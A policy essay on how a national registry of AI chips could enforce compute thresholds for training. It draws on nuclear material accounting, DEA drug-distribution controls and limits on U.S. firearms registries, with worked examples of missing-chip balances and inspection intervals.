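Registering every gaming card would leave officials with millions of harmless records to sort through. CNAS suggests that its register could exempt purchases of eight or fewer chips, as long as such purchases remain a small part of the market. But a buyer could get around that rule by placing 125 orders of eight chips, for a total of 1,000. Exempting people based on how many chips they hold in total would be safer. Buyers would then have to file once their holdings exceeded the limit, and a gamer selling an old card would not have to file anything. Shops could report unusually large orders to help officials find buyers who failed to file.

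### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put results from many AI tests on a single scale to compare models that had been given different tests, and estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP would take one thirty-sixth as much two years later, or about 3 × 10²³, which is well under the draft agreement's ban threshold. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of three times a year, which gives 1.1 × 10²⁴, just above the threshold.

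The registration threshold has to fall as fast. A threshold of 800 chips would drop to 89 after two years at the slower rate and 22 at the faster one. At those rates, the 16-chip threshold would fall to a single H100 in two and a half years or 19 months, and soon afterwards it would cover ordinary gaming computers. Training methods can also improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of seven on its own. They consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable and doubt that it is possible, so their draft also restricts research into better training methods. A national law that did not restrict such research would have to keep lowering its thresholds.

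These rates may exaggerate the danger from very small clusters. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs far more than small ones. In a hypothetical example, one technique makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient. An average drawn from large models could therefore be too high for a cluster of 16 chips.

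Most of Anthropic's 2026 models already fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. IT之家 reports that McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms and thinks progress could speed up as AI takes over more of the research. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for regulating large developers, even though it expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

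As hardware gets cheaper, a fixed filing threshold would cover more and more universities and small companies, some of which would not know that they had to file. CNAS estimates that chips' performance per dollar doubles roughly every two years. At that rate, the $500,000 that bought 16 H100s in 2025 would buy the equivalent of 64 in 2029.

### Who may change the threshold

Under the draft agreement, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Either country could veto it, so one reluctant member could undo any tightening. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest regular meetings of an expert panel. They also point to the EU AI Act, which lets the Commission revise the FLOP threshold without a full vote in Parliament.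 The FRONTIER Act would give the US Commerce Department a similar power, but only to raise the number.

A national regulator should probably be able to lower the registration threshold by ordinary rule, with a few months' notice, because the people newly required to file have done nothing wrong and filing is a small burden. Lowering the limit on training is more serious because it turns lawful research into an offense, so legislators may reasonably want a vote on it. If they take years to hold that vote, though, developers could train models that the original limit was meant to prevent.

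### Chips sold before the law

A register that began with new chips would leave out the millions already in use. One argument for leaving them out is that new production will soon far exceed the old stock. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They have a point, since one percent of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025 was about 160,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 18 days if someone brought them together.

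Their plan combines owners' declarations with several years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Officials would compare the two and visit buyers who declared less than the sales records show. These records reliably identify the first buyer but are much less useful after a few private resales.

Monitoring would begin with the largest clusters, on the first day for those above 10,000 H100-equivalents, by day 10 for those above 1,000 and by day 100 for those above 100. Finding the remaining clusters above 16 could take two years, although the legal deadline for declaring them is 120 days. The early dates are realistic only if governments have located most large clusters before the law takes effect.

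Scher and colleagues suggest incentives for small owners. A government could buy their chips outright, or offer cheap electricity to those who move them into a monitored building. Manufacturers could also add location tracking to security updates, but an owner hiding chips would not install them. The problem shrinks a little over time because most AI chips stay in use for only a few years, but better algorithms let the remaining chips do more. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, an unregistered H100 can do as much in its third year as nine could in its first.

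## Nuclear material accounting as a model

Once chips are registered, someone has to keep checking that they are still where the register lists them. Operators of nuclear plants have done this with uranium and plutonium for decades, and several proposals for counting chips borrow their methods.

### How a licensed plant keeps its books

An American company needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to hold plutonium or enriched uranium. *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material* (Part 74 in the Code of Federal Regulations) sets out the accounting rules. Reporting starts at one gram, and the duties grow with the quantity. Most companies with more than 350 grams must check their whole stock at least once a year, while those with 2 kilograms of plutonium, or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, must generally do so every six months. A chip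 law could have similar tiers, with a yearly declaration from a university laboratory and a monthly count at a large cloud company.

Nuclear plants keep separate accounts for each part of the site. *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006) describes the system at Thorp, a British plant that dissolved spent reactor fuel in acid to recover the uranium and plutonium. Operators divided Thorp into "material balance areas," such as fuel storage, dissolving and chemical separation, and recorded everything that entered or left each area to keep a running total, called the book stock. At least every six months, they shut the plant down, measured the material present and compared it with the book stock. Dividing the plant this way shows roughly where a loss happened. For a chip owner, the natural area would be a building or a single data hall.

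When nuclear material moves between American companies, both sides report it. The shipper files by the end of the next working day, and the receiver files within ten days of the delivery. The report is still widely known as Form 741, although companies now file it electronically. According to *Instructions for Completing Nuclear Material Transaction Reports (DOE/NRC Forms 741 and 740M)* (Shoemaker, 2020), a company must also file one when it corrects its own stock figures.

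The reports go into a national database, which the NRC's *Nuclear Material Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS)* describes as a record of who possesses, uses and ships the material, including imports and exports. Companies also submit a periodic balance report (Form 742) and a list of what they found in their latest stock check (Form 742C). The database projects what each company should hold from its earlier filings. If the company's report differs, the company has 30 days to resolve the discrepancy. The NRC estimates that the two forms together take a large company 11 hours and a small one 4 hours.

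Part 74 also requires the larger plants to guard against dishonest employees. Their accounting systems must be able to detect false records created by any one employee, or by certain pairs of employees working together, and the bookkeepers must be independent of the people who run production. These rules work well when the company itself is honest, but a training ban also has to catch dishonest companies, which may tell both their bookkeepers and their production staff to hide violations.

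International nuclear inspectors need to be independent of the government they are checking, because it may be the one diverting the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, and its European counterpart, Euratom, both had a continuous presence at the Thorp reprocessing plant. They had their own instruments and took their own samples. A chip regulator would need the same independence, even though its powers would come from national law.

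### The material balance and its errors

At the end of each period, the accountants work out how much material is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

Part 74 calls the same figure the inventory difference. It is positive when the plant has less material than its books show and negative when it has more.

A plant that handles liquids or powders almost never gets a balance of exactly zero, because scales and laboratory tests are slightly off and some material stays behind in pipes and filters. Accountants estimate the balance's standard error, which is the typical size of the combined measurement error, and raise an alarm only if the balance exceeds a threshold. The IAEA traditionally sets this threshold at two or three standard errors. A lower threshold catches smaller losses but causes more false alarms.

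Under Part 74, a plant with large amounts of plutonium must investigate and report any difference that exceeds both three standard errors and 200 grams. Because a larger standard error raises this threshold, the rule alone would reward imprecise measurement, so Part 74 also limits the standard error. At the most sensitive plants, it must stay below 0.1% of the "active inventory," which is roughly the sum of opening stock, receipts, removals and closing stock, excluding material that sat untouched throughout.

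Even good measurement can leave a worrying gap at a large plant. The IAEA expects a standard error of 1% for plutonium reprocessing, which is 80 kilograms a year at a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms annually. That is ten times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms, the approximate amount of plutonium at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses a smaller figure of 4 kilograms, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*.

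If the alarm is set at three standard errors, the yearly balance would have to show 240 kilograms missing before anyone investigated. Assuming measurement errors are normally distributed, a theft of 8 kilograms raises the chance of an alarm only from about 0.13% to 0.19%, so the alarm offers almost no protection against it. A theft would have to reach about 370 kilograms to have a 95% chance of triggering the alarm. A thief could take material without falsifying any record and rely on measurement error to explain the loss. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for).

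If the plant calculated a balance every month, each would cover about 670 kilograms, and the alarm threshold would fall to 20 kilograms. A thief could still take less than that each month, so accountants also add up the differences from successive months. Random errors partly cancel in that sum, but the error from a scale that always reads slightly high does not, and taking more measurements with that scale doesn't help.

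The 1% figure comes from experience in the 1970s, and a modern plant may do better. Part 74 limits the standard error to 0.125% of active inventory for reprocessing. Under that limit, a plant of this size that checked its stock every nine months would have a standard error of up to about 15 kilograms, still nearly two significant quantities.

Critics of the IAEA have emphasized this gap. Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) warned that inspectors at Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to produce about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, would be unable to detect the loss of tens of kilograms. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) reached a similar conclusion about fuel plants in general. Both groups oppose reprocessing, but their arithmetic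 is hard to dispute. Their argument is weaker if it treats the material balance as the only safeguard. The IAEA also uses cameras and inspectors, and Scher and colleagues note that it has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities.

### The leak at Thorp

In April 2005, Thorp's managers discovered that 83,000 liters of dissolved fuel had leaked from a broken pipe onto the floor of a shielded cell that nobody normally enters. The fuel contained 22,000 kilograms of uranium and about 160 kilograms of plutonium (20 significant quantities), according to World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*. For months nobody knew that it was missing, although none of it had been stolen or had escaped from the building.

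The Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) describes the warnings that staff missed. The leak may have begun in July 2004. That summer, the difference between the amount of material sent to the dissolving area and the amount measured there went slightly beyond its normal range, but the accountants were not concerned. Samples from the cell's drainage pit contained uranium in November and February, but investigators found no sign that anyone had acted on them. The pit's level gauge had given more than 100 false alarms, and operators had investigated two of them. The gauge was showing a normal level when the camera inspection revealed the liquid.

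The pipe broke completely around January 15, 2005, and in March the balance showed a large loss. The loss was real, but staff put it down to a mistake in a complicated calculation. Because Thorp was a modern plant with welded pipes, they thought a paperwork error was far more likely than a leak. They spent weeks looking for the error, and managers sent a camera into the cell only on April 20, after further measurements and a new calculation.

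Efforts to improve the accounts helped cause the leak. The broken pipe fed a tank that hung from the roof so that operators could weigh its contents. Burrows and colleagues explain that, from 1996, operators stirred these tanks for longer, and when they were only partly full, to see whether this made measurements more accurate. The extra shaking eventually cracked the pipe. The operating company was prosecuted and fined £500,000, and the official investigation produced 55 recommendations and actions, according to Modern Power Systems' *HSE publishes Thorp report*.

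Part 74 gives the most sensitive American plants a fixed time to find the cause of an alarm and requires them to telephone the NRC if they fail. If a test points to a sudden loss of more than 2 kilograms of plutonium, they normally have to stop the work involved until they have investigated. A chip law should include a similar deadline. An owner who could not explain a shortage within, for example, a week would have to report the serial numbers of the missing chips and stop shipping chips out of the building.

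### The same balance for chips

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s at the start of a period. It receives 20,000 more and ships or scraps 7,000, so its books show 113,000. Its staff then count 112,700.

100,000 + 20,000 − 7,000 − 112,700 = 300 chips unaccounted for

The missing chips are under 0.3% of the stock, and a discrepancy that small would be a good result at a plutonium plant. But 300 H100s at 40% utilization can complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 97 days.

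A chip regulator should not copy the nuclear tolerance. Even with a standard error of only 0.1% of the book stock, or 113 chips, an alarm set at three standard errors would not sound until 339 chips were missing. The regulator does not need that tolerance, because each chip is a separate object with its own number. The IAEA distinguishes bulk material, such as liquid or powder, from individually identifiable items, such as fuel assemblies. In an area that holds only items, the agency expects the balance to be zero and investigates any other result.

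Many of those problems will be innocent. A technician may have swapped a faulty chip without recording it, or a delivery may have been on a truck on the day of the count. Part 74 requires plants to set a cutoff for transfers so that they count every item exactly once. Comparing serial numbers makes an investigation much easier, since the company then has a list of 300 particular chips, each with a last known location. It would also reveal if 300 chips had disappeared and 300 unrecorded ones had arrived, which would leave the total unchanged.

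A company could also leave dead chips or empty casings in its racks and move the working chips elsewhere. The nuclear equivalent is an operator who empties a container but leaves its entry in the books unchanged. Comparing the closing stock with the records cannot reveal this, because the false stock figure matches them. An inspector has to test the items themselves, or at least a random sample of them.

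### How often to count

The IAEA bases the timing of its checks partly on how long a thief would need to turn nuclear material into a bomb component. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in spent fuel and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The equivalent for chips is the time a stolen batch would need to finish a prohibited training run. The next table shows how many H100s, at 40% utilization, could finish a run between one count and the next.

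| Time between counts | Missing chips needed for 10²⁴ FLOP | Missing chips needed for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 4,200 | 42,000 |
| 30 days | 970 | 9,700 |
| 90 days | 325 | 3,250 |
| 180 days | 160 | 1,600 |

These numbers are the equivalent of a significant quantity in nuclear accounting. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a six-monthly count like the one at plutonium plants would come too late to stop the 300 missing chips from completing a prohibited training run. A 90-day count would come about a week before the run finished, which leaves little time to find the chips, especially since a count doesn't show where they went. Monthly counts would leave more than two months for the search. They should also be practical, since an operator can read most serial numbers over its own network and, unlike a plutonium plant, doesn't have to drain tanks to take inventory.

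The table assumes that all the missing chips come from one owner. If ten companies each lost 30, no single loss would look alarming, but someone who collected the chips would still have 300. The regulator therefore has to add up shortages across the country, much as the American nuclear database combines every company's reports.

### Where the comparison fails

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sets out an early version of chip accounting. Countries would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of each of their most advanced AI chips to an international body, and would do the same for chipmaking machines. They could keep data center chips only in factories, data centers, storage sites and facilities that destroy chips, except for limited time in transit. Inspectors would aim to detect "many" chips in undeclared places, so the plan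 allows for a few going undetected. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, verification would be no harder than in nuclear arms control.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) agrees that AI chips are comparable to nuclear material, because both are expensive, measurable and available from only a few suppliers. It treats chip registries as the counterpart of nuclear accounting and rates them highly for enforcing a treaty. But it also notes that border detectors cannot pick up chips, which are not radioactive, and that people can copy a model's weights but not plutonium.

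The market for AI chips also differs from the market for nuclear material. Nobody in the United States may hold more than trivial amounts of plutonium without a license, so almost every legitimate holder already keeps accounting records. Companies buy AI chips by the million and resell them. Neither a material balance nor sampling from the register can detect chips whose owner never registered them.

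The most serious weakness is that counting chips would not detect their misuse, even if every owner filed. A count can reveal stolen plutonium because theft reduces the stock, but a misused chip is still there to be counted. The company in the example could use its remaining 112,700 H100s for a prohibited run of 10²⁶ FLOP, finish in 26 days and still have all of them at the next count.

Nuclear inspectors have a milder form of this problem. A reactor holds the same number of fuel assemblies after a year of operation as before, but plutonium has formed inside them. The IAEA therefore also uses records of the reactor's heat output to calculate how much plutonium it made. Operators of enrichment plants can also enrich uranium further than their license allows, and Part 74 requires them to run a separate program to detect this. Both processes leave a physical product that inspectors can measure,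 whereas a training run leaves a file, and the next job overwrites the chips' memory.

For chips, the closest equivalents to a reactor's operating records are power readings and logs of the jobs that ran. They are easier to fake than a reactor's heat output. Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator could split one large training run so that it appears in the log as several smaller jobs.

Counting chips is enough when they are switched off. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require owners to shut down any group of chips whose use inspectors could not establish, and inspectors would keep checking that the chips stayed off. Inspectors could confirm this fairly easily, because AI chips need racks, cooling and network cables to work. Scher and Thiergart give the example of chips stacked on a table, which could not be running. A shutdown would be very expensive for a commercial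 operator, though, so a national regulator could probably use it only as a last resort.

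## Controlled-drug registration as a model

Opioid painkillers resemble AI chips more than nuclear material does, because many people lawfully hold them and they change hands constantly, while almost nobody may hold plutonium. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 requires every company that makes, imports or distributes these drugs, every pharmacy that sells them and every doctor who prescribes them to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Registrants may pass the drugs only to each other until a pharmacy or doctor supplies a patient. This is called a closed system of distribution, and any movement of a legal drug out of it is called "diversion". The system had 1.7 million registrants in 2019, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019).

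The Act sorts drugs into five schedules by medical use and risk of abuse. The strictest paperwork applies to Schedule I drugs, which have no accepted medical use, and Schedule II drugs, which include the opioid oxycodone.

### One shipment of oxycodone

A pharmacy ordering oxycodone from a distributor must use DEA Form 222 or a digitally signed electronic equivalent, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Orders for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2018) requires for each distribution. The order goes to one supplier and lists the drug, the package size and the number of packages. The DEA runs the authority that issues the digital certificates for electronic orders (Federal Register, 2005), so a supplier can check that an order came from a registrant.

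The distributor ships the drug and reports the sale, at least once a quarter, to a DEA database called ARCOS (the Automated Reports and Consolidated Orders System). *Drug Control* (2020), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, puts the number of transactions reported to ARCOS at more than 72 million a year, from about 1,250 companies. Manufacturers and distributors both report, so officials can compare their accounts of the same sale. Pharmacies do not report to ARCOS, so the database has only the distributor's account of a sale to a pharmacy.

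The pharmacy keeps its own record of what arrived and counts its stock at least every two years. If it discovers a theft or loss, it has one business day to tell the DEA in writing. ARCOS does not track the drug beyond the pharmacy. State databases record which patients received it, and in 2019 the DEA's access to them ranged from fairly easy in some states to none in Vermont.

### The duty to report suspicious orders

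Suppliers do the first screening, because the DEA doesn't review orders before they ship. Each supplier must run a system that identifies suspicious orders, including those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern. The supplier must report a suspicious order to the DEA, then either refuse to ship it or investigate. It may ship the order only if it finds that diversion is unlikely.

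Judge Pillard's opinion in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2017) describes how one of these systems failed. Masters, a drug wholesaler, paid $500,000 in 2009 to settle charges that it had not reported suspicious orders from rogue internet pharmacies. It then installed a program that held an order if the customer asked for more doses in 30 days than in any of the previous six calendar months, ordered more often, or broke its usual pattern. Employees were supposed to call the pharmacy, verify its explanation and obtain a list of everything it had dispensed in the past month.

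On hundreds of occasions, Masters employees neither properly investigated a held order nor reported it. They deleted some held orders and reduced others until the program no longer held them. One pharmacy said it served two small nursing homes, but Masters had no record that anyone had asked for the homes' names. At another, customers paid cash for 85% of their controlled prescriptions, a common sign of illegal sales. Employees noted that they were filling some orders "with reservation," but did not tell the DEA about their concerns.

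The legal dispute was largely about how sure a supplier must be before it reports an order. An administrative law judge thought Masters had to report only orders it considered likely to be diverted. The DEA's acting head disagreed, saying suspicion requires far less evidence, and revoked the company's registration. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the revocation and agreed that an order outside a customer's six-month pattern was suspicious unless an investigation had dispelled the suspicion. The court did not have to decide the scope of the separate duty to investigate before shipping.

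Pillard also explains why trimming an order was no defense, even though it may have reduced the amount of oxycodone shipped. The attempt to buy too much was strong evidence against the pharmacy, and Masters had kept that evidence from the DEA. A chip seller could hide similar evidence by advising a customer to order 500 chips instead of 5,000, so a chip law should require sellers to report orders they refuse, reduce or cancel.

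### Inspection under the drug laws

Section 880 of title 21 of the U.S. Code lets DEA inspectors enter registered premises at reasonable times, after they show their credentials and a written notice. They may copy the required records, count the stock and take samples. Unless the owner consents in writing, they may not examine financial data, prices or sales data other than shipping records.

Inspectors generally need either the owner's consent or an administrative warrant from a judge. They can get the warrant without suspecting a crime if they show "a valid public interest in the effective enforcement" of the drug laws that justifies the inspection. The eCFR's *Administrative Inspections* requires the application to give the date of the last inspection or state that there has not been one, which suggests that the passage of time can be a sufficient reason. An inspector who asks for consent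 must tell the owner about the right to refuse. Anyone who keeps obstructing an inspection after a judge has issued a warrant faces arrest.

Much of this statute would transfer easily to chips. Inspectors would count serial numbers instead of pills and test a sample of the chips. The exclusion of financial data would be a problem, because a cloud company's invoices can reveal a customer that it left out of its reports, and an inspector limited to shipping records would never see the invoices.

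The DEA aims to inspect manufacturers of Schedule I and II drugs every year, and other manufacturers and distributors as circumstances require. Its headquarters also gave each field office an annual work plan. One investigator complained to the Justice Department's inspector general that the plan meant inspecting the same registrants repeatedly, and staff said it left little time for suspicious ones. A chip regulator should reserve some of its inspectors' time for unplanned visits.

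### What happened during the opioid epidemic

Suppliers delivered 76 billion doses of the opioids oxycodone and hydrocodone from 2006 to 2012, about 250 for every person in the country, according to ARCOS data reported in Anchorage Daily News' *Drug Enforcement Administration allowed huge growth in painkiller supply as overdose deaths* (2019). Some small towns received far more per person. In 2018 a House committee disclosed that distributors had shipped 20.8 million opioid pills over about a decade to two pharmacies in Williamson, West Virginia, a town of some 3,000 people. Shipments of nearly 7,000 pills per resident should have led to an early investigation, even though pharmacies also serve people from outside town and many customers had genuine prescriptions.

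The growth was hard to see as a warning partly because the DEA had approved it. The agency sets a national production quota for each of these drugs, and it raised the oxycodone quota from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 in 2013. It made no large cut until 2017. The distributors' trade association emphasized this in its reply to the inspector general, *HDA's statement on Inspector General's DEA report*, published in Chain Drug Review. The association had an obvious interest in shifting the blame, but the quota figures support its point. The quotas do not excuse companies like Masters, which had much better information about individual pharmacies.

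The data also arrived late. Some companies reported monthly and others quarterly, so analysts waited for a full year of figures before drawing up lists of suspects. A problem that emerged in early 2018 might not appear on a list until 2019. Companies did not have to report nine opioid compounds to ARCOS.

The suspicious-order reports had worse problems. About 1,400 manufacturers and distributors had to file them, but the DEA's central database contained reports from only eight of them, all of which had signed special agreements after earlier violations. The others sent theirs to local field offices. When the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General asked several offices for the reports, staff could not find them. GAO learned that some offices kept them on paper in accordion folders. Suppliers also did not have to explain why an order looked suspicious.

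The DEA also did little automatic analysis of the data it did have. Staff mostly searched ARCOS when a field office asked about a particular company. Officials told GAO about one algorithm, which they ran quarterly to compare large purchases in an area with its population. That test should have flagged a town like Williamson, although GAO does not report when the DEA began using it. Faster reporting might have helped less than expected. Most of the industry groups GAO interviewed saw little value in reporting suspicious orders in real time, because diversion shows up as a trend over months.

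Even when investigators found a culprit, sanctions were slow. The DEA can suspend a registration immediately if there is an imminent danger to public health or safety, but it issued only 5 immediate suspension orders in fiscal year 2015, down from 59 in 2011. Part of the drop came from two large operations in Florida ending. Staff also described a judge's criticism of the agency's evidence and a "toxic" relationship between investigators and DEA lawyers. In ordinary revocation cases, the head of the DEA took an average of 302 days to decide after receiving a judge's recommendation, and the registrant could keep trading in the meantime.

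Annual opioid overdose deaths rose from about 3 per 100,000 Americans in 2000 to 15 in 2017. Much of the later increase came from heroin and illegally made fentanyl, which never passed through the closed system. Neither audit estimated how many lives better enforcement would have saved, but they show that the government collected the shipment records for years without the staff, software or working procedures to use them.

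Congress ordered a central database of suspicious orders in 2018, and the DEA opened it in October 2019. Suppliers who use it must give a reason for each report. A newer tool shows a distributor how much of a drug a customer bought from each of its suppliers over the past six months. The DEA introduced a new analysis platform in 2021, and GAO now lists all four of its recommendations as implemented. All of this could have existed a decade earlier, so a chip regulator should have its analysts and software ready before the first reports arrive.

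### Registered buyers and unusual chip orders

A closed system for chips would allow a sale only if the buyer was registered or held too few chips to need to register. The seller would check this before shipping, and the buyer and seller would both sign an electronic order that updated the register at once instead of at the end of the quarter.

The top of the chip supply chain is easier to supervise than the drug industry. There are only a few large chip designers, and five companies hold most of the world's AI computing capacity. All other owners together held about 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If they held an average of 100 each, there would be 46,000 of them worldwide, compared with the DEA's 1.7 million registrants. Because there were so many doctors and pharmacies, the DEA often registered them without checking what they said about their past. A chip regulator could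 probably check every applicant.

Unusual orders are harder to define for chips than for drugs. A pharmacy's sales depend on how many sick people live nearby, so they change slowly. A company building its first data center may go from no chips to 10,000 in a month for legitimate reasons, and a rule like Masters's would hold every such order. The same rule would miss a cloud company that normally buys 50,000 chips a month and diverts 5,000 of them.

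Sellers would do better to compare the order with the buyer's facilities. Ten thousand H100s need about 13 megawatts before cooling, so the seller could ask for the building's address and electricity contract, much as Masters was supposed to ask for a list of drugs dispensed. The seller would have good reason to report a buyer with no building and no power supply. But an order that size was worth about $300 million at 2025 prices, which gives the seller a strong incentive to accept a weak explanation, so the regulator should run its own checks on the same data.

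A chip registry also has to combine reports from different sellers. A buyer who ordered 900 H100s from each of ten suppliers would look fairly ordinary to each, but could use all 9,000 to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. The DEA's tool for distributors is a possible model, although competing chip sellers should probably see only a customer's total purchases.

The resale market for chips has no close equivalent in the drug trade. Patients use up their pills, and unwanted stock goes to specialized firms that return or destroy it and report to ARCOS. Chips work for years and may have several owners. Professional brokers could register and screen orders as drug distributors do. A university selling one old cluster has no past orders to compare the sale with, so it should only have to check that the buyer is registered and record the transfer. Neither requirement would stop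 smugglers, who avoid registered sellers or lie to them.

### Revoking a chip owner's registration

A pharmacy that loses its registration soon runs out of drugs to sell, but a company that lost its chip registration could keep using the chips it already had. Drug laws allow officials to seal a registrant's remaining stock after a suspension or revocation, and for chips that power would matter much more than the ban on new purchases. Sealing would also have to be fast, because 1,000 H100s could complete ten runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in the 302 days that the head of the DEA typically took to act. A chip regulator would need the power to suspend a registration first and hold a hearing within days.

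Drug companies register each place of business separately, which lets the DEA act against a single warehouse. Registering each data center separately would let a chip regulator act against one site. This matters because a threat to suspend an entire large cloud company would not be very believable. Suspension would cut off hospitals, banks and government offices that had done nothing wrong.

A chip law could easily avoid two gaps in the drug rules. First, the Justice Department's inspector general found that someone who lost a registration could apply for a new one the next day, and that the DEA then had to prove its case again. One doctor moved to another state and got a new registration over the objections of the office that had revoked the old one. Second, a corporation that bought an entire pharmacy company could keep using the company's registration without telling the DEA. A chip law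 should impose a waiting period after revocation and require a new review whenever a registrant changes owners.

### Tracking transfers instead of balancing stocks

Nuclear accountants check whether a plant still has all its material, while the DEA pays more attention to who is buying how much and whether those amounts make sense. The analyses GAO suggested in 2020 included comparing the drugs each company acquired with those it sold or disposed of. This is essentially the nuclear material balance, and the DEA had not been running it routinely even though it already had the data.

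An inventory balance would not have caught the worst pharmacies, which could fill thousands of fraudulent prescriptions and still account for every pill because each sale was legal on paper. Investigators recognized these pharmacies by sales patterns such as a high share of cash payments or a lack of ordinary medicines. Chip purchases could expose prohibited training in the same way, but only if they did not fit the company's declared business.

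Drug controls work by tracking transfers, because a pill has to change hands before anyone can misuse it. But a cloud company can rent 10,000 chips to a new customer in another country without moving them, so neither an order form nor a transaction database would record the rental.

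## Firearms registries and the laws that limit them

Congress lets the DEA keep a national database of drug shipments but forbids a comparable database of ordinary gun sales. Gun owners' organizations fought for that prohibition, largely because many owners feared that the government would one day use a list of their names to take their guns. A chip register could meet similar resistance, and its opponents would probably ask for limits like those in the gun laws.

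Anyone in the business of selling guns needs a license from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) and must record every sale, but the dealer keeps the records. In 1978 ATF proposed that dealers send in quarterly reports of their sales. Congress cut $4.2 million, the project's expected cost, from the agency's budget. It also added a rider, a condition on how an agency may spend its money, that barred ATF from using funds for "consolidating or centralizing" dealers' records.

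The Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 went further by adding a sentence to section 926(a) of title 18 of the U.S. Code that bars any new rule moving dealers' records to a government facility or setting up a registration system for guns, owners or sales. The sentence binds ATF, but Congress could still create a registry by law. The rider also covers how ATF handles records it already has. GAO's *Federal Firearms Licensee Data* (1996) concluded that ATF can still legally centralize some records when doing so is incidental to a specific task.

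### Tracing one gun

No federal database matches the serial numbers of ordinary pistols to their owners. To trace a pistol found at the scene of a shooting, police send its make, model and serial number to ATF's National Tracing Center in West Virginia. Staff there ask the manufacturer which wholesaler bought the pistol, then ask the wholesaler which shop bought it. The shop has 24 hours to tell them who the buyer was. A clerk finds the serial number in the sales book and pulls the form that the buyer filled in.

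If the shop has closed, its records should be at the tracing center, because dealers must send them to ATF within 30 days of going out of business. ATF stores them as nonsearchable images, according to GAO's *Firearms Data* (2016), so staff have to find the dealer's file and page through the scans until they reach the sale. ATF told Congress that it held about 920 million such records in November 2021, most of them digital. Another rider forbids it to retrieve them electronically by a buyer's name. Even a successful trace usually ends at the first retail buyer. If that person later sold the pistol privately, federal law generally required no record of the sale.

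Records like these would seriously hamper a search for chips. Suppose inspectors find 200 undeclared H100s in a warehouse, and the same buyer has 800 more running elsewhere. A searchable register would show at once who last held the 200 and what else that company had bought. Without one, inspectors would have to call the chip designer, the server maker and each reseller in turn. The other 800 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 36 days, so a ten-day trace would take more than a quarter of the time available to stop it.

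Riders known as the Tiahrt amendments have also, since 2003, generally restricted gun-trace data to police and prosecutors and kept it out of civil lawsuits. A related rider requires the FBI to destroy identifying records of approved gun buyers within 24 hours of the background check. A chip register would need some secrecy too, since competitors can infer a company's plans from its chip purchases. But a rule as strict as the Tiahrt amendments could stop customs or energy officials from comparing the register with their own data.

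Even with these restrictions, GAO counted 25 ATF databases that dealt with firearms, 16 of which had information about retail buyers. It examined four that ATF used for tracing and found that two had not always complied with the rider on centralizing records. In one case, ATF had kept closed dealers' records on a single server. The other involved a program that ran from 2007 to 2009. ATF deleted both sets of data in March 2016.

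GAO also found a smaller problem in the database of multiple sales, where ATF had kept more than 10,000 names for too long. Dealers must tell ATF when one person buys two or more handguns within five business days, and ATF's policy is to delete certain details after two years if no trace has involved the gun. The lapse was small for an agency with hundreds of millions of records, but it gave opponents of gun registration an example to cite. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had helped request the audit, later wrote to GAO about centralized gun records and cited "numerous instances" of noncompliance. A chip regulator that missed its own deletion deadlines could expect similar complaints.

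### One routine inspection a year

To check compliance, ATF may inspect a dealer's records and stock without a warrant, but only once in any 12 months. The limit does not apply when ATF is tracing a particular gun or investigating someone other than the dealer. ATF can also ask a judge for an administrative warrant, according to *Firearms Legal Info*, an archived ATF page. The Supreme Court upheld this type of warrantless compliance inspection in *United States v. Biswell* (1972).

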